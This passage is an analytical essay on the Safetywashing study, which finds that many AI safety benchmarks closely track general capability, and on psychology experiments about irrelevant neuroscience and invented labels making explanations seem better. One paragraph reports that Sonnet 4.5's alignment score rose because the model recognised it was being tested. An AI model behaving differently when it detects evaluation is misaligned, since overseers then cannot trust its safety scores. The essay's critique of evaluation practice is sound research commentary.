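The analysis began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. After the scores were put on a common scale, each model's capability score was calculated as a weighted sum of its 12 results, using the weights that separate the models most. This sum, called the first principal component, captured about 71 percent of the variation among the models.

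Next, they ranked the models by capability and by results on each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. For n models without ties, the correlation equals 1 − 6S/(n³ − n), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. It is 100 percent when the rankings are the same and −100 percent when one is the reverse of the other.

Here is an invented example with five models, where 1 is the best rank:

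| Model | Capability | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2 |

For truthfulness, only models B and C rank differently than they do for capability, each by one place, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90 percent. For jailbreaks, S is 26 and the correlation is −30 percent. A company that replaced model D with model A could announce progress on truthfulness even if it had only built a more capable model, but it could not count on being able to do so for jailbreaks.

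The real benchmarks varied just as widely. In the table below, a higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a good score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
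| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. Ren and colleagues call this the jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking two things differ because they have different names.

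The choice of formula can even change which model appears better calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. A model that is always 50 percent confident and right half the time is therefore perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90 percent confident and right nine times in ten. A common measure, the Brier score, adds a term for uncertainty to the calibration error. The term is p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy at a given confidence level. Lower scores are better, and the first model gets 0.25 while the second gets 0.09, so the second appears better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Across the language models in the study, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure that leaves out the extra term.

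Ren and colleagues suggest three reasons capability research gets called safety: companies want good publicity, researchers want grants, and work by safety teams or famous safety researchers gets the label by default, even when it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from an ordinary capabilities paper. The third resembles the cultural definitions of MI. But they studied benchmarks, not people, so they cannot tell how often any of the three happens. Their closest evidence is a complaint that Google DeepMind reported part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's creators had included that part only for comparison with the real test.

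### Can good safety work also track capability?

A property can matter for safety and still improve as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues accept that a more capable model may really be more truthful. They argue that truthfulness will then probably improve without help from safety researchers, who should work on problems that larger models will not solve. This is sensible advice about where to spend money, but it does not show that a truthfulness benchmark fails to measure safety.

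A correlation across models also cannot show whether a particular method works. If a new technique makes a given model more truthful without improving its other abilities, that is progress on safety, however closely truthfulness and capability are correlated across models. Ren and colleagues know this, but they think researchers and companies too often stop holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular. The companies that spend most on capability may also spend most on safety, which would produce a correlation even if the two kinds of work were unrelated.

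A low correlation does not make a benchmark useful either, as Ren and colleagues point out, since a random number would pass the test. With 26 models, many of them from the same few developers, figures near their 40 percent threshold for a "low" correlation are also uncertain. By a rough calculation, an observed 33 percent is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 60 percent. A strong negative correlation can also mislead, because a company could do very well on the biosecurity test by releasing a model that knows very little about anything.

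Ren and colleagues go well beyond their data in the boldest conclusion of *Safetywashing*, which calls alignment theory a "counterproductive paradigm", partly because scores on benchmarks such as MT-Bench track capability. MT-Bench measures whether a chatbot's answers please people, which is what "alignment" came to mean in industry. The theorists were mostly worried about systems that hide their goals, which MT-Bench does not test for. The shared name leads to distrust of an older research programme based on the results of a product test. Hendrycks, who proposed the study, has long argued against relying on such theory, though ETHICS, one of the benchmarks that failed the study's test, was his own.

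The Sonnet 4.5 tests from 2025 are a later and more worrying example of the problem that *Safetywashing* describes. The model's alignment score improved because of its ability to recognise tests, and a company that looked only at the score could have reported its best result ever. A correlation calculated from older models would not have revealed this. Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis as training methods change, because a benchmark that once measured something distinct can stop doing so.

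### Irrelevant neuroscience and empty names

The cases so far don't show whether words alone can change a reader's judgement of a finding. Psychologists have tested this with neuroscience explanations. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the original study, which Deena Weisberg and four colleagues published in 2008. Participants read short accounts of psychological findings and rated an explanation of each.

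One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad explanation, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, only restated the finding. Some participants read these explanations with an added remark that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe. The remark explained nothing, but 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students rated the bad explanations higher when they included remarks like this. The 48 experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when they included irrelevant neuroscience.

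The added neuroscience made the explanations longer, and people tend to like long explanations. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) separated the effects of length and neuroscience in a study of 322 people and found that each made an explanation more satisfying.

Väth and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 430 people, from school leavers to neuroscience professors, though they had hoped for 1,000. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised the ratings given by people with little expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise increased. Ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations. In a classroom version, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated explanations of a single finding, and they rated the good explanation without neuroscience highest. Väth and colleagues also cite Bennett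 and McLaughlin's meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild but clear effect on laypeople.

An influential 2008 experiment suggested that a brain image makes an article more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people, and when they added the original data, the estimated effect was close to zero. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, found that prior beliefs also affect credibility. People who read about an invented neuroscience study judged it sound when its result agreed with what they already believed, and criticised it when the result did not.

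Two other experiments come closer to research labels because they changed only a name. In one experiment from *The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017), 160 people read about characters who behaved oddly, such as Randy, who took a painting from his office after a colleague jokingly told him to. Everyone read that the character had a tendency to behave this way, but half also read that the tendency was called "Depathapy". The invented name made the explanation more satisfying. A later experiment suggested that people took the name as a sign of an underlying cause.

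Hemmatian and Sloman found in *Explaining without Information* that people thought less of an explanation if its label was not established in their community, even when the label only renamed the thing to be explained. This held when experts had coined the label. An established term such as "mechanistic interpretability" might therefore have an advantage over an unfamiliar description of the same analysis.

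### From laypeople to reviewers

These experiments are weak evidence about peer review in AI. Most participants were laypeople who spent a few minutes on a few sentences. A reviewer has a whole paper, with methods and results, and usually some training in the subject. Such training reduced the effect in both the 2008 study and the 2024 replication. Participants mostly rated how satisfying an explanation was, while reviewers decide whether to accept a paper. In Bennett and McLaughlin's analysis, neuroscience affected how satisfied people were with something more than whether they found it convincing.

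It is also unclear whether the effect extends beyond neuroscience. *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015), by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, concludes that the bias is specific to neuroscience and that the discipline's prestige does not easily account for it. They suggest that laypeople regard the brain as the best explanation of the mind. Other experiments, cited by Väth and colleagues, found a broader preference, across several sciences, for explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes. If this broader preference explains the effect, talk of neurons and circuits inside an AI model could well have the same appeal. If the bias is specific to neuroscience, such talk might still appeal to people, but only to those who think of a neural network as a kind of brain.

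Researchers could find out by adapting the original experiment. They would show reviewers good and bad explanations of a chatbot's mistake, half of which would include an accurate but irrelevant sentence about which attention heads were active. Expertise should keep reviewers who work on interpretability from being swayed by that sentence. It may protect others less, such as an image recognition specialist asked to review a conference paper on language models.

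The experiments apply more directly outside peer review. Ministers, journalists and investors mostly read summaries, and many of them know no more about this subject than the novices in Weisberg's study knew about the brain. They are also the most likely to hear that a model has passed an "alignment" or "mechanistic interpretability" check without learning which check it was.
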